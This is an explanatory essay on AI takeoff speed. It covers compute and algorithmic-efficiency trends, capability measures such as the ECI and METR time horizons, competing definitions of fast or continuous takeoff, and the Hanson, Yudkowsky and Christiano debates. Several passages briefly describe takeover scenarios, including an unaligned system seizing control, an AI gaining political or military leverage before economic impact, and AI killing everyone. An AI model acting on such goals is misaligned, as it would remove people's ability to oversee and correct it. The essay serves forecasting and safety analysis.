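# AI takeoff speed: whether progress comes in jumps, and why continuous progress can still be fast

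## What grows when AI improves

AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems that can do a modest share of human cognitive work to systems that exceed people at nearly all of it. Researchers disagree about how long this transition will take and whether capability will rise smoothly or in jumps. These disputes are separate from disagreements about timelines, the field's term for when advanced AI will arrive. A forecaster who expects the first broadly capable systems in 2045 may expect a takeoff of six months, while one who expects them in 2028 may expect a takeoff of fifteen years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting methods for RAND, also treats the speed of capability gain as a separate dispute.

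Most accounts of takeoff build on an idea from the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine "is the last invention that man need ever make".

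The argument implies that machines will keep improving, but it leaves open whether one round of redesign takes a week or a decade, and how much each round gains. It also starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone, whereas current systems do some of the design work and people do the rest. Estimating the length of takeoff therefore requires knowing what goes into a better machine and how fast each input grows.

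### Compute, algorithms and labour

The leading AI systems are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers find good values for these numbers by training the model. The model processes text or attempts tasks in batches, and after each batch a procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to improve its next outputs. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The total number of FLOP used in training is the model's training compute.

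The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Developers increase compute by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.49 times more performance each year since 2023. The two rates multiply to about 5.2, close to the growth of compute itself. The periods do not match exactly, but the comparison suggests that most of the growth comes from larger budgets and only a minor part from cheaper computation.

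Algorithmic efficiency is the second input. Better training methods let a model reach the same capability with less compute. The term also covers gains from cleaner or better-chosen training data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the company's much older GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Anson Ho gives this example in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 opinion piece from Epoch AI, and uses such comparisons to derive a two- to fivefold efficiency gain per year.

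Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Suppose a developer trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in the reference year. Its next model uses 4 times as much compute, with new methods that need only a third as much compute to reach any given result. Effective compute is then 4 × 3 = 12 times the original. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP.

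The efficiency factor is much less certain than the compute factor. Ho's best guess, with all stages of training included, is a gain of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The published estimates he collected for the first and largest stage, pre-training, range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. If compute grows 5 times a year and efficiency grows 10 times, effective compute grows 50 times a year. Multiplying the low ends of the two intervals gives 8 times a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 300. This range overstates the spread, because both factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but it shows that nearly all of the uncertainty comes from algorithmic efficiency.

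The estimates differ so much for several reasons. The simplest method is to pick a level of capability, list the models that reached it, and see how quickly the compute they needed fell. That requires knowing each model's training compute, which companies often keep secret, and having a test that stays informative for years, which few do. The estimates also cover different periods and stages of training. The best-known older estimate, about 3 times a year, uses pre-training data from 2012 to 2023, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate at 16 to 60 times for models from 2023 to 2025, including later stages of training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also includes the later stages but estimates only 3.5 times, though a key part of that calculation relies on only two families of models. Ho (2024) points out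 in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that "the same level of performance" may mean something different on each benchmark, so the measured rate can change with the test.

The two factors may not be separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP, so the benefit of the same invention grew with the size of the training run. If that holds generally, some of the measured progress that seems to come from many new ideas actually comes from scaling up a few old ones, and efficiency would improve more slowly if compute stopped growing. The experiments used far less compute than commercial models do, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to current systems.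 Effective compute is still a useful summary, but multiplying the two factors, as in the example above, is a simplification.

Human research labour, the third input, produces the efficiency gains but does not itself appear in the product. *When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes much of this work as painstaking: adjusting settings, running thousands of tests and comparing the outputs of models. It also cites an estimate by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, that fewer than 100 people may be behind the biggest innovations. Researchers also need compute, because they have to test most ideas about training in trial runs. If AI systems took over this labour, the output of the research would become one of its inputs, which is Good's loop in present-day terms.

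### Training a model and running copies of it

Developers pay for training once per model. Training produces a file of numbers, which they can copy. Running a copy, called inference, requires far less computing power than training, and the same chips can do both.

Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips for three months, and running one copy of the finished model takes 10 chips. When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run 10,000 copies, each with everything the model has learned. A company that wants 10,000 more human engineers has to find people who have each spent twenty years growing up and studying. Transformer reports that in Davidson's scenario, once AI matches a top human scientist, companies run thousands or even millions of copies to do their own research.

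AI can contribute more through better models and through more copies of them. The number of copies depends on the stock of chips and on how much compute each copy needs. The two routes are partly linked, because reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so a developer can get better answers from a finished model by using more compute on each. A test result therefore depends on both the model and the compute used to run it, but effective compute counts only training.

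### How researchers measure capability

Researchers measure what these inputs yield with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark can distinguish between models only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. Similarly, two recent models would both get close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within years, and some within months. Each benchmark also covers only one kind of work, and developers can train for it, so a high score may overstate how well a model does other work.

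The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round the narrow band by joining many benchmarks into one scale. The method, which Ho and colleagues set out, assigns one number *C* to each model for its capability and two numbers to each benchmark, *D* for its difficulty and *α* for how sharply it separates weaker from stronger models. The predicted score is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With *α* = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and two units above, 88%. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores together (in the original paper, 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks). Two models that never took the same test become comparable through the other models that link their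 tests.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each model a single number is a strong simplification. They found that some of Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on a programming benchmark and fell short on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. More recent models are also uneven. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164, but on a version of the index restricted to software engineering, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The index also shares the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines, so it doesn't measure any kind of work that all of them leave out.

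METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a more tangible quantity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits an S-curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

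A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. The model also can't do every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and a colleague who knew the code would be quicker. Horizons can also be very different outside the fields METR chose. A lead author of the original study, in a post for METR (2026), puts horizons for using a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter.

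Estimates of long horizons are imprecise because few tasks are hard enough to make a model fail. The same post gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

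The most serious gap is in work that a program cannot score. METR's earlier tasks all had to be scored automatically, and Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favors clear-cut problems over the messy ones in real jobs. METR's newer tests lend the objection some support. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so leaving out this kind of work matters for any forecast about AI that improves AI.

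### The shape of a curve depends on its scale

No measure of AI capability has a true zero and equal steps, as temperature in kelvin does. Epoch AI set the ECI's scale by convention, stretching and shifting the raw results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 would score 150. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 2.65. This rescaling is harmless because it leaves a straight line straight, but the relative spacing between models depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve.

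Time horizons seem better founded because minutes have a zero and a unit, but they are minutes of human work, so going from one hour to two isn't necessarily half as large an improvement as going from two to four. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Taken literally, that would lead to the odd conclusion that the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the whole distance from no AI at all to Opus 4.5.

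The choice of measure matters because the time horizon grows roughly exponentially with the capability score. Ho and colleagues found that exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58) gives an approximate time horizon in minutes, where *C* is their capability score. The table applies this formula to five OpenAI models and shows how far each had progressed from GPT-4 toward GPT-5.

| Model | Capability score | Share of the way, by score | Horizon from the formula | Share of the way, by minutes |
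|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 0% | 4 min | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 16% | 7 min | 2% |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 53% | 30 min | 15% |
| o4-mini | 2.47 | 83% | 93 min | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 100% | 181 min | 100% |

By score, o1-mini has covered about half the distance, but by minutes it has covered only about a seventh, with most of the improvement coming at the end. The same test results therefore show steady progress when plotted by score and accelerating progress when plotted by minutes. A chart that bends upwards is weak evidence of acceleration without a stated reason to prefer its vertical axis.

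Some facts stay the same on any capability scale that keeps the models in the same order. These include which of two models is more capable, when a model first reached a given level, and therefore how many months passed between one level and the next. The length of a takeoff is also such a fact, so people can measure it in calendar time once they agree on what counts as its beginning and end.

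## What "continuous", "fast" and "accelerating" mean

People who argue about takeoff speed often mean different things by it. Some call a takeoff fast because a single breakthrough would set it off, others because the whole transition would be over within a year, and others because each year would bring more progress than the year before. They may also be thinking of different places, since an AI company could go through the transition in its own laboratory long before the wider economy does.

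### The size of the largest step

Progress is continuous if each new system is only slightly ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases, measures each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. It singles out jumps of more than 100 years.

Suppose the best score on some test has risen by 2 points a year and now stands at 40. In two years' time the trend predicts 44, but a new system scores 64. The extra 20 points would have taken ten years at the old rate, so this is a ten-year jump. In general,

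step size in years = (actual value − value predicted by the trend) ÷ (earlier rise per year).

The result depends on how one draws the trend. When AI Impacts fitted a single straight line to all land speed records, it found no jump of more than ten years. When it fitted separate lines to different periods, it found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years in the same records.

When growth compounds, the size of a jump also depends on the trend line it is measured against, so a claim that progress jumped needs to specify that line. Suppose the time horizon of the best model has doubled every six months, from 15 minutes to 30 and then to 60, and a model with a horizon of 240 minutes immediately follows. The new model is two doublings, or one year, ahead of the exponential trend, but four years ahead of a straight line through the past year, which rises by 45 minutes a year.

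### How long takeoff lasts

The main definitions of takeoff's length use different start and end points. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, to AI that far surpasses them. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo lists Bostrom's three classes on the AI Impacts website: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

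Bostrom's "moderate" category is very wide. It includes takeoffs of three months and nine years, which would leave governments in very different positions. Most of the current dispute falls within this category. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson gives about a 10% chance that takeoff takes less than three months and an 80% chance that it takes less than ten years, which leaves 70% in between. He measures takeoff from an earlier starting point than Bostrom does, but the comparison still shows that Bostrom's labels now do little to distinguish between forecasts.

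In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects gradual progress, instead defined slow takeoff by its effect on the world economy, without naming any level of AI. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected the same pattern at other speeds, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debate this definition at length, with Eliezer Yudkowsky defending the view that takeoff will be abrupt.

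To double in *n* years, output must grow at an average rate of 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year. That is about 9% for a doubling in eight years, 19% in four years, 41% in two years and 100% in one year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, output takes about 23 years to double. So the test is whether the world will spend four years growing at an average of about 19% or more a year before it has a year of 100% growth.

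Only total growth over the four years matters, so the test is easier to pass than the word "slow" suggests. If annual growth starts at 3% and doubles every year, it runs 3%, 6%, 12%, 24%, 48%, 96%. Output more than doubles in the four years from 6% to 48%, so this is a slow takeoff, even though growth rises from an ordinary 3% to nearly 100% in five years. If growth instead quadruples every year, it runs 3%, 12%, 48%, 192%. Output rises by only 76% in the four years before the 192% year (including an extra year at 3% at the start), so this is a fast takeoff.

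Kokotajlo checked whether world output had ever broken the same fourfold rule by doubling over some period without first doubling over a period at most four times as long. He found only two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The earlier case is less certain because the records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution didn't break the rule. If these estimates are right, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first such event in about five thousand years.

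Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* turns the yes-or-no test into a number by dividing each doubling time by the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. In his historical table, the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and the five since then had ratios below 2. He also considers a simpler economic measure, the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%.

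His main measure, however, is based on what AI can do, and runs from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely. Davidson weights the tasks by what people earned from them in 2020, so answering emails would count for 3% if people earned 3% of all wages from it. AI counts as able to do a task only if firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year of giving them priority, and if there are enough chips to run the AI in place of all the workers who do the task. Davidson estimates that AI that met the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

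Timing on this measure starts when AI *could* do the work, even if hardly any firms use it yet. That makes it more sensitive to early progress than Christiano's measure, but nobody can get it directly from published statistics. Davidson acknowledges that his capability measures come from a growth model and that most of them are not straightforward to measure.

### Whether the rate rises

Progress accelerates when its percentage growth rate goes up, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. A quantity that grows tenfold every year is growing fast, but it is not accelerating in this sense. An economy that grows by 2%, then 2.5%, then 3% is accelerating, though slowly. Whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it, as with capability scores and time horizons.

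If growth accelerates enough, any number of doublings can fit within a fixed period. Suppose output doubles in 8 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the last. The doublings take 8, 4, 2, 1, ½ years and so on, and their total never reaches 16 years. Growth is called hyperbolic when its percentage rate keeps rising with size like this. A real economy would reach some physical limit first, so the example describes growth only up to that limit. According to Davidson's report, Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that each doubling would take about half as long as the last.

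Hyperbolic growth can also look either smooth or sudden. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of world output over the last 10,000 years. It fits a single hyperbolic trend, so one could call it continuous, but on a scale of millennia the Industrial Revolution seems sudden. The essay calls such trends "continuous, but fast".

### Inside one developer or across the economy

A company could build AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work while most of the economy runs as before. Davidson therefore separates capabilities takeoff, a change in what AI systems can do, from impact takeoff, a change in their effect on the world. Sarma and colleagues use three stages: capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They attribute much of the disagreement among forecasters to differences in what they are forecasting, but add that people still disagree widely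 when they use the same definitions and information.

Davidson expects about three years between the 20% and 100% marks for capability. If the AI does what people intend, he expects about ten years between its actual use in 20% of economic tasks and its use in more than 95%. He expects impact to take longer because new technologies usually take decades to affect growth, workers and firms facing replacement will resist, and people will be cautious about handing over decisions. He also describes a case in which impact takeoff is faster than capability takeoff, because regulation keeps AI out of most work until a system that no longer follows human intentions seizes control.

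Even when only capability is measured, takeoff speed depends on which tasks are counted. Davidson gives about a 25% chance that AI will go from being able to do 20% of tasks in the whole economy to 100% within a year, but about a 10% chance when he counts only tasks in AI research and development. He expects AI to automate AI research earlier than other work. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it should therefore be able to do more than 20% of AI research and already be speeding up its own improvement, so the whole-economy measurement starts when progress is faster.

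### Four invented worlds

Four simple scenarios show how far these measures can diverge. Each describes how the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do changes over time.

In the smooth and slow world, the share rises by 2 percentage points a year throughout. Economic growth climbs from 3% to 25% a year over several decades and stays there.

In the smooth and fast world, a new system appears every month. The share has always grown by 7% of its current value each month, which takes it from 20% to 100% in about two years. Annual economic growth is 3%, then 5%, then 15%, and output doubles in the following year.

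In the world with a jump and a plateau, the share rises by 2 percentage points a year until it reaches 20%, when one new system takes it straight to 60%. After that it rises by only 1 point a year. Economic growth peaks at 8% while firms adopt the new system, and then falls back.

In the world with a jump and a fast rise, the share also goes from 20% to 60% in one step. It then gains 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 13 points over the next six months, reaching 100%. Economic growth is still 3% when the jump comes, and output doubles within the following year.

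| World | Largest step, in years of earlier progress | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks | Percentage growth of the share | Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth and slow | no jump | 40 years | falls | slow |
| Smooth and fast | no jump | 2 years | constant | fast |
| Jump, then plateau | 20 years | 40 years | falls after the jump | no verdict |
| Jump, then fast rise | 20 years | 6 months | rises after the jump | fast |

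The smooth and slow world takes as long as the world with a plateau, although only the second has a jump. The smooth and fast world and the one that jumps and then grows quickly are both fast by Christiano's test, so a fast takeoff by his definition needn't involve any discontinuity. His test doesn't classify the world with a plateau, because output there never doubles in either four years or one. Only one world accelerates, and it isn't the smooth and fast one, whose constant rate is high enough to make it fast. If Bostrom's classes covered the same interval, even the six-month takeoff would be moderate.

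Whether takeoff counts as fast also depends on whether we measure AI systems or the economy. Suppose regulators and cautious firms in the smooth and fast world spread the adoption of AI over fifteen years, so that growth rises gradually past 19% and reaches 100% only much later. The developers' systems improve exactly as before, but Christiano's test now classifies the takeoff as slow.

### The dispute over "slow takeoff"

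Christiano used "slow takeoff" for a world in which "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner". He expected weaker systems to transform the economy before the most powerful ones arrived, while in a fast takeoff the weaker systems would matter little. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* concludes that a slow takeoff is in some sense necessarily faster, because when the two are charted, the slow curve is above the fast one at every point.

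If superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, gradual progress changes the world more in the years before it. Suppose it arrives in 2040 in two worlds, and AI has been raising growth since 2030 in one but has almost no effect until 2039 in the other. By 2035, the gradual world has changed more. Yudkowsky objects that the arrival dates may differ. Someone who expects gradual progress usually also expects superintelligence to come later, perhaps in 2050, and then the abrupt world is far ahead by 2041. He thinks it is misleading to say that AI has more impact sooner in the gradual world, since the impact may come sooner relative to superintelligence but later relative to today. His objection seems right about calendar dates, but it doesn't affect Christiano's main claim, which is about how much the world will have changed by the time the most powerful systems appear.

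The blogger Raemon has a more practical complaint in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon used to think "slow takeoff" meant a longer one, and expects policymakers to make the same mistake. Raemon even thinks, with low confidence, that smooth takeoffs will tend to be shorter, because AI would be helping to develop better AI all along. The post proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. One reader replied that "fast" naturally refers to the slope of the curve, which is reasonable but not what Raemon meant by it. "Smooth" is clearer than "slow" about the size of the steps, but it could describe a takeoff lasting six months or sixty years.

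### What GDP can miss

Gross domestic product (GDP) is an attractive measure because governments already publish it. Davidson adds that it tends to rise with technology, productive capacity and military power. Kokotajlo argues that it can miss the change that matters most, which he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both this loss and higher growth, but the two may require different capabilities and take different lengths of time.

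He gives several reasons the point of no return could come first. The skills needed to win a political or military struggle may be easier to develop than those needed to run a whole economy. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but it could be worth the price to a political faction. Faster growth also requires factories, robots and new products, which take years to build, while a takeover might need only enough influence to stop people from interfering. Rival governments might also keep their best systems secret, so that little of the technology reaches the market.

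Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output picked up noticeably only around 1850. Christiano disputes the example. By his figures, the population of the United Kingdom grew an average of 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Even the lower rate was far above earlier ones. Over the 6,000 years up to AD 1000, it would have multiplied the world's population about 4,000 times, while common estimates put the actual increase closer to 50 times. On this reading, growth in the leading countries was already detectably faster by 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought, but kept his general view.

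Christiano also expects AI products to reach the market much faster than earlier inventions did, within the months or years before a substantially better version exists. Their disagreement depends largely on how long firms take to adopt an AI system compared with how long it takes for a far better one to appear. If adoption takes three years and a far better system appears every six months, GDP will lag several generations behind the best AI, whereas if adoption also takes six months, GDP will be a fairly good guide to how capable the best AI is.

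Yudkowsky goes further than Kokotajlo. He expects economic growth to stay near 5% a year until AI kills everyone, so the statistics would never show a year of explosive growth. He argues that regulation, rather than technology, already limits progress in important fields. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, and most of the time after that is spent on bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add very little to output.

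GDP can also make gradual AI progress look sudden. Suppose AI and people do interchangeable work, so that total output is the sum of what each produces. Human output stays at 100, while AI output triples every year: 1.2, 3.7, 11, 33, 100, 300. The total first doubles within one year when it goes from 200 to 400. Over the four years before that, it rises from about 101 to 200, just short of doubling, so this takeoff narrowly misses counting as slow by Christiano's test. A little growth in human output would make it slow. If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when the total is only 112.5, including 12.5 from AI. The takeoff is then fast by Christiano's test, even though AI output has grown at the same percentage rate all along.

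Christiano proposed the threefold dividing line. He thought at the time that AI output was already growing faster than that, but he expected other factors to make takeoff slower than this simple calculation implies. The main factor was that AI and people produce more together than separately, so growth would begin to rise earlier. Critics who think people will soon add little to AI's work reject this argument. Christiano also raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as defined by his own test, from 30% to 40–50% at that time, with almost all of it in scenarios close to the dividing line.

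Large advances in AI may also hardly show up in GDP. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if the stock of equipment and the level of technology stay fixed. The way statisticians add up prices can hide further gains. If AI makes half of a fixed basket of goods ten times cheaper, the basket's price falls to 55% of what it was. Making that half ten thousand times cheaper would still leave the price at just over 50%.

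Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasts, proposes a measure that doesn't depend on prices. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* measures progress by how many years' worth, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI could do all their intellectual work. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for months while physical technology hardly changes, then delivers centuries of progress within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI needs physical automation to keep improving, so the change is visible earlier but still takes only a matter of years. Cotra suspects that many people who are unconcerned about the risks expect no takeoff at all, even if they expect AGI soon, because they think automating research would speed it up only modestly.

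## Whether human-level AI would arrive in a jump

Researchers who expect a takeoff disagree about how it would begin. Some expect AI to pass through the human range of ability in small steps, so weaker systems would change the world before stronger ones exist. Others expect AI to remain a collection of useful tools until one advance produces something far more capable.

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether human-level AI would arrive in a jump on a blog in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries and no identifiable moment when it happened. He thought progress consisted of many small pieces of knowledge, so no single discovery would put one project far ahead.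 Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years once researchers had built human-like AI.

Hanson also assumed that the first human-level AI would be a computer copy of a human brain, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano argued for gradual progress without that assumption, and he and Yudkowsky debated his argument in 2021.

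### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known argument for a jump comes from human evolution. A chimpanzee has about four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey, and a person has about four times as many as a chimpanzee. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to language, mathematics and spacecraft. If AI is similar, one increase in a system's size could matter far more than the previous one, even though both multiply the size by the same factor.

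Yudkowsky's version of the argument depends more on how evolution works than on brain size. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time. It shaped our ancestors' brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, yet the same kind of brain could later design nuclear plants. He infers that a small design change can enable many kinds of work at once, and that AI researchers could come across such a change too.

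The transition was also short by evolutionary standards. Astral Codex Ten puts it at about seven million years, or 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. For AI research, which began roughly seventy years ago, 1.4% is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so a transition that short would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. There is no reason to think AI and evolution progress at proportional speeds, and the post treats the comparison as forced. But the comparison does show that a transition with many intermediate stages can still be too short for those stages to affect the economy.

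Christiano replies that evolution selected only weakly for the ability to produce technology. Chimpanzees gained little from being better at designing tools or passing on knowledge, so simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities could go unused for a long time. AI developers want useful systems, so they will look for such changes directly. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department. When the company opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions, but only because the managers had neglected an obvious improvement.

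Yudkowsky accepts that progress should look somewhat different when people aim for general ability. He objects that Christiano gives a reason why the example of human evolution might not apply, then returns to smooth progress as the default without justifying it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he asks how much ability each improvement in design would add, and points out that human evolution is the only case we have seen of general intelligence developing.

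Both men can accept that small changes sometimes have large effects. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* observes that the disagreement depends on whether human engineers would fail to find those changes. Human evolution is good evidence that such changes exist, but weak evidence that a deliberate search would find one late and all at once, because evolution was not a deliberate search. Even *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which critiques Christiano's reply, moves only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

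### A missing ingredient

An important ingredient, known in the debate as the "secret sauce", could remain undiscovered for years even while many people were looking for it. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Wright brothers, whose earlier prototypes were not simply slower versions of the 1903 Flyer. He also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which surprised specialists. He says its components may all have had precedents, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them.

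He sketches how this could happen with general intelligence. Suppose it requires perception, imagination, a store of concepts, memory for events and memory for skills, all of which chimpanzees have, plus an ability to reflect on one's own thinking. A laboratory that had built everything except the ability to reflect might have a system of little economic value. Adding that ability would then produce a large gain from little work.

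Whether such a system improves suddenly depends on how its parts improve. A hypothetical machine with 20 parts that must all work at the same time produces nothing if one part is missing. If instead all 20 parts exist but each works only 80% of the time, independently of the others, the machine succeeds in about 1% of attempts. Raising each part's reliability to 90% raises the success rate to 12%, while 95% gives 36% and 99% gives 82%. The success rate rises steeply, but the machine works some of the time throughout. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if some part is absent, or so poor that the whole system is useless, until shortly before human-level AI arrives.

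Christiano thinks such cases are uncommon in the history of technology and that AI applications have depended relatively little on single insights. He grants that an individual project may fail until its team learns about a technique such as batch normalisation, which makes training more stable. But the leading projects already use the known techniques, so one more idea is unlikely to give them an enormous gain.

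Christiano makes a similar argument about generality, the ability to learn almost any kind of work. If generality is very useful, developers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it, so it will first appear in AI that is otherwise weaker than a person. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but says it doesn't establish a slow takeoff. Christiano would also have to show that such a system could transform the economy for several years before anyone greatly improved it or built a much more powerful successor. The first general AI might also have skills that early humans lacked when they began to reason abstractly, such as writing computer code and doing precise arithmetic, which it could already have learned from large datasets.

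Yudkowsky suggests that the Transformer was the missing ingredient for predicting text. Christiano replies that it helped significantly but didn't produce a huge jump compared with making models larger. Yudkowsky answers that a dangerous new method might not do much better on existing tests either, but might improve much faster on tasks that few people were studying.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares Transformers with LSTMs and finds that the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. That single invention therefore mattered a great deal, but researchers got the larger benefit only as they increased compute, which they could do in steps. So a missing ingredient can be decisive in the long run without causing a jump when someone finds it.

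Language models pose a more direct challenge to Hanson's position. If ability consists of many separate pieces of knowledge, one might expect separate systems for translation, programming and conversation, each built by specialists. Yudkowsky regards GPT-3's range of abilities as evidence against this, and he told Christiano that events between 2015 and 2020 had gone against Hanson even more than he himself had expected. One training method did turn out to cover many fields, which is evidence against the need for a separate invention in each, but this doesn't show whether the method improves gradually.

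### Unused resources

A missing ingredient could be more dangerous if there is an overhang, which here means a stock of compute, data or known methods that one new idea could put to use at once. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a laboratory that had just found a working AI design could run it on 100 times as many chips, whereas evolution could not give the first humans brains a hundred times larger in a single generation. Some of the AI's thoughts might also be 10,000 times faster than ours.

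The size of the step depends on how much compute the prototype used. Suppose a small team makes the discovery with $10 million of compute, and its parent company can redirect $1 billion of compute to a second run. At the same prices, the second run uses a hundred times as much compute. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, that is almost three years of growth in the time it takes to train the model. If the prototype had used $500 million, the company could only double the compute, which is less than six months of normal growth.

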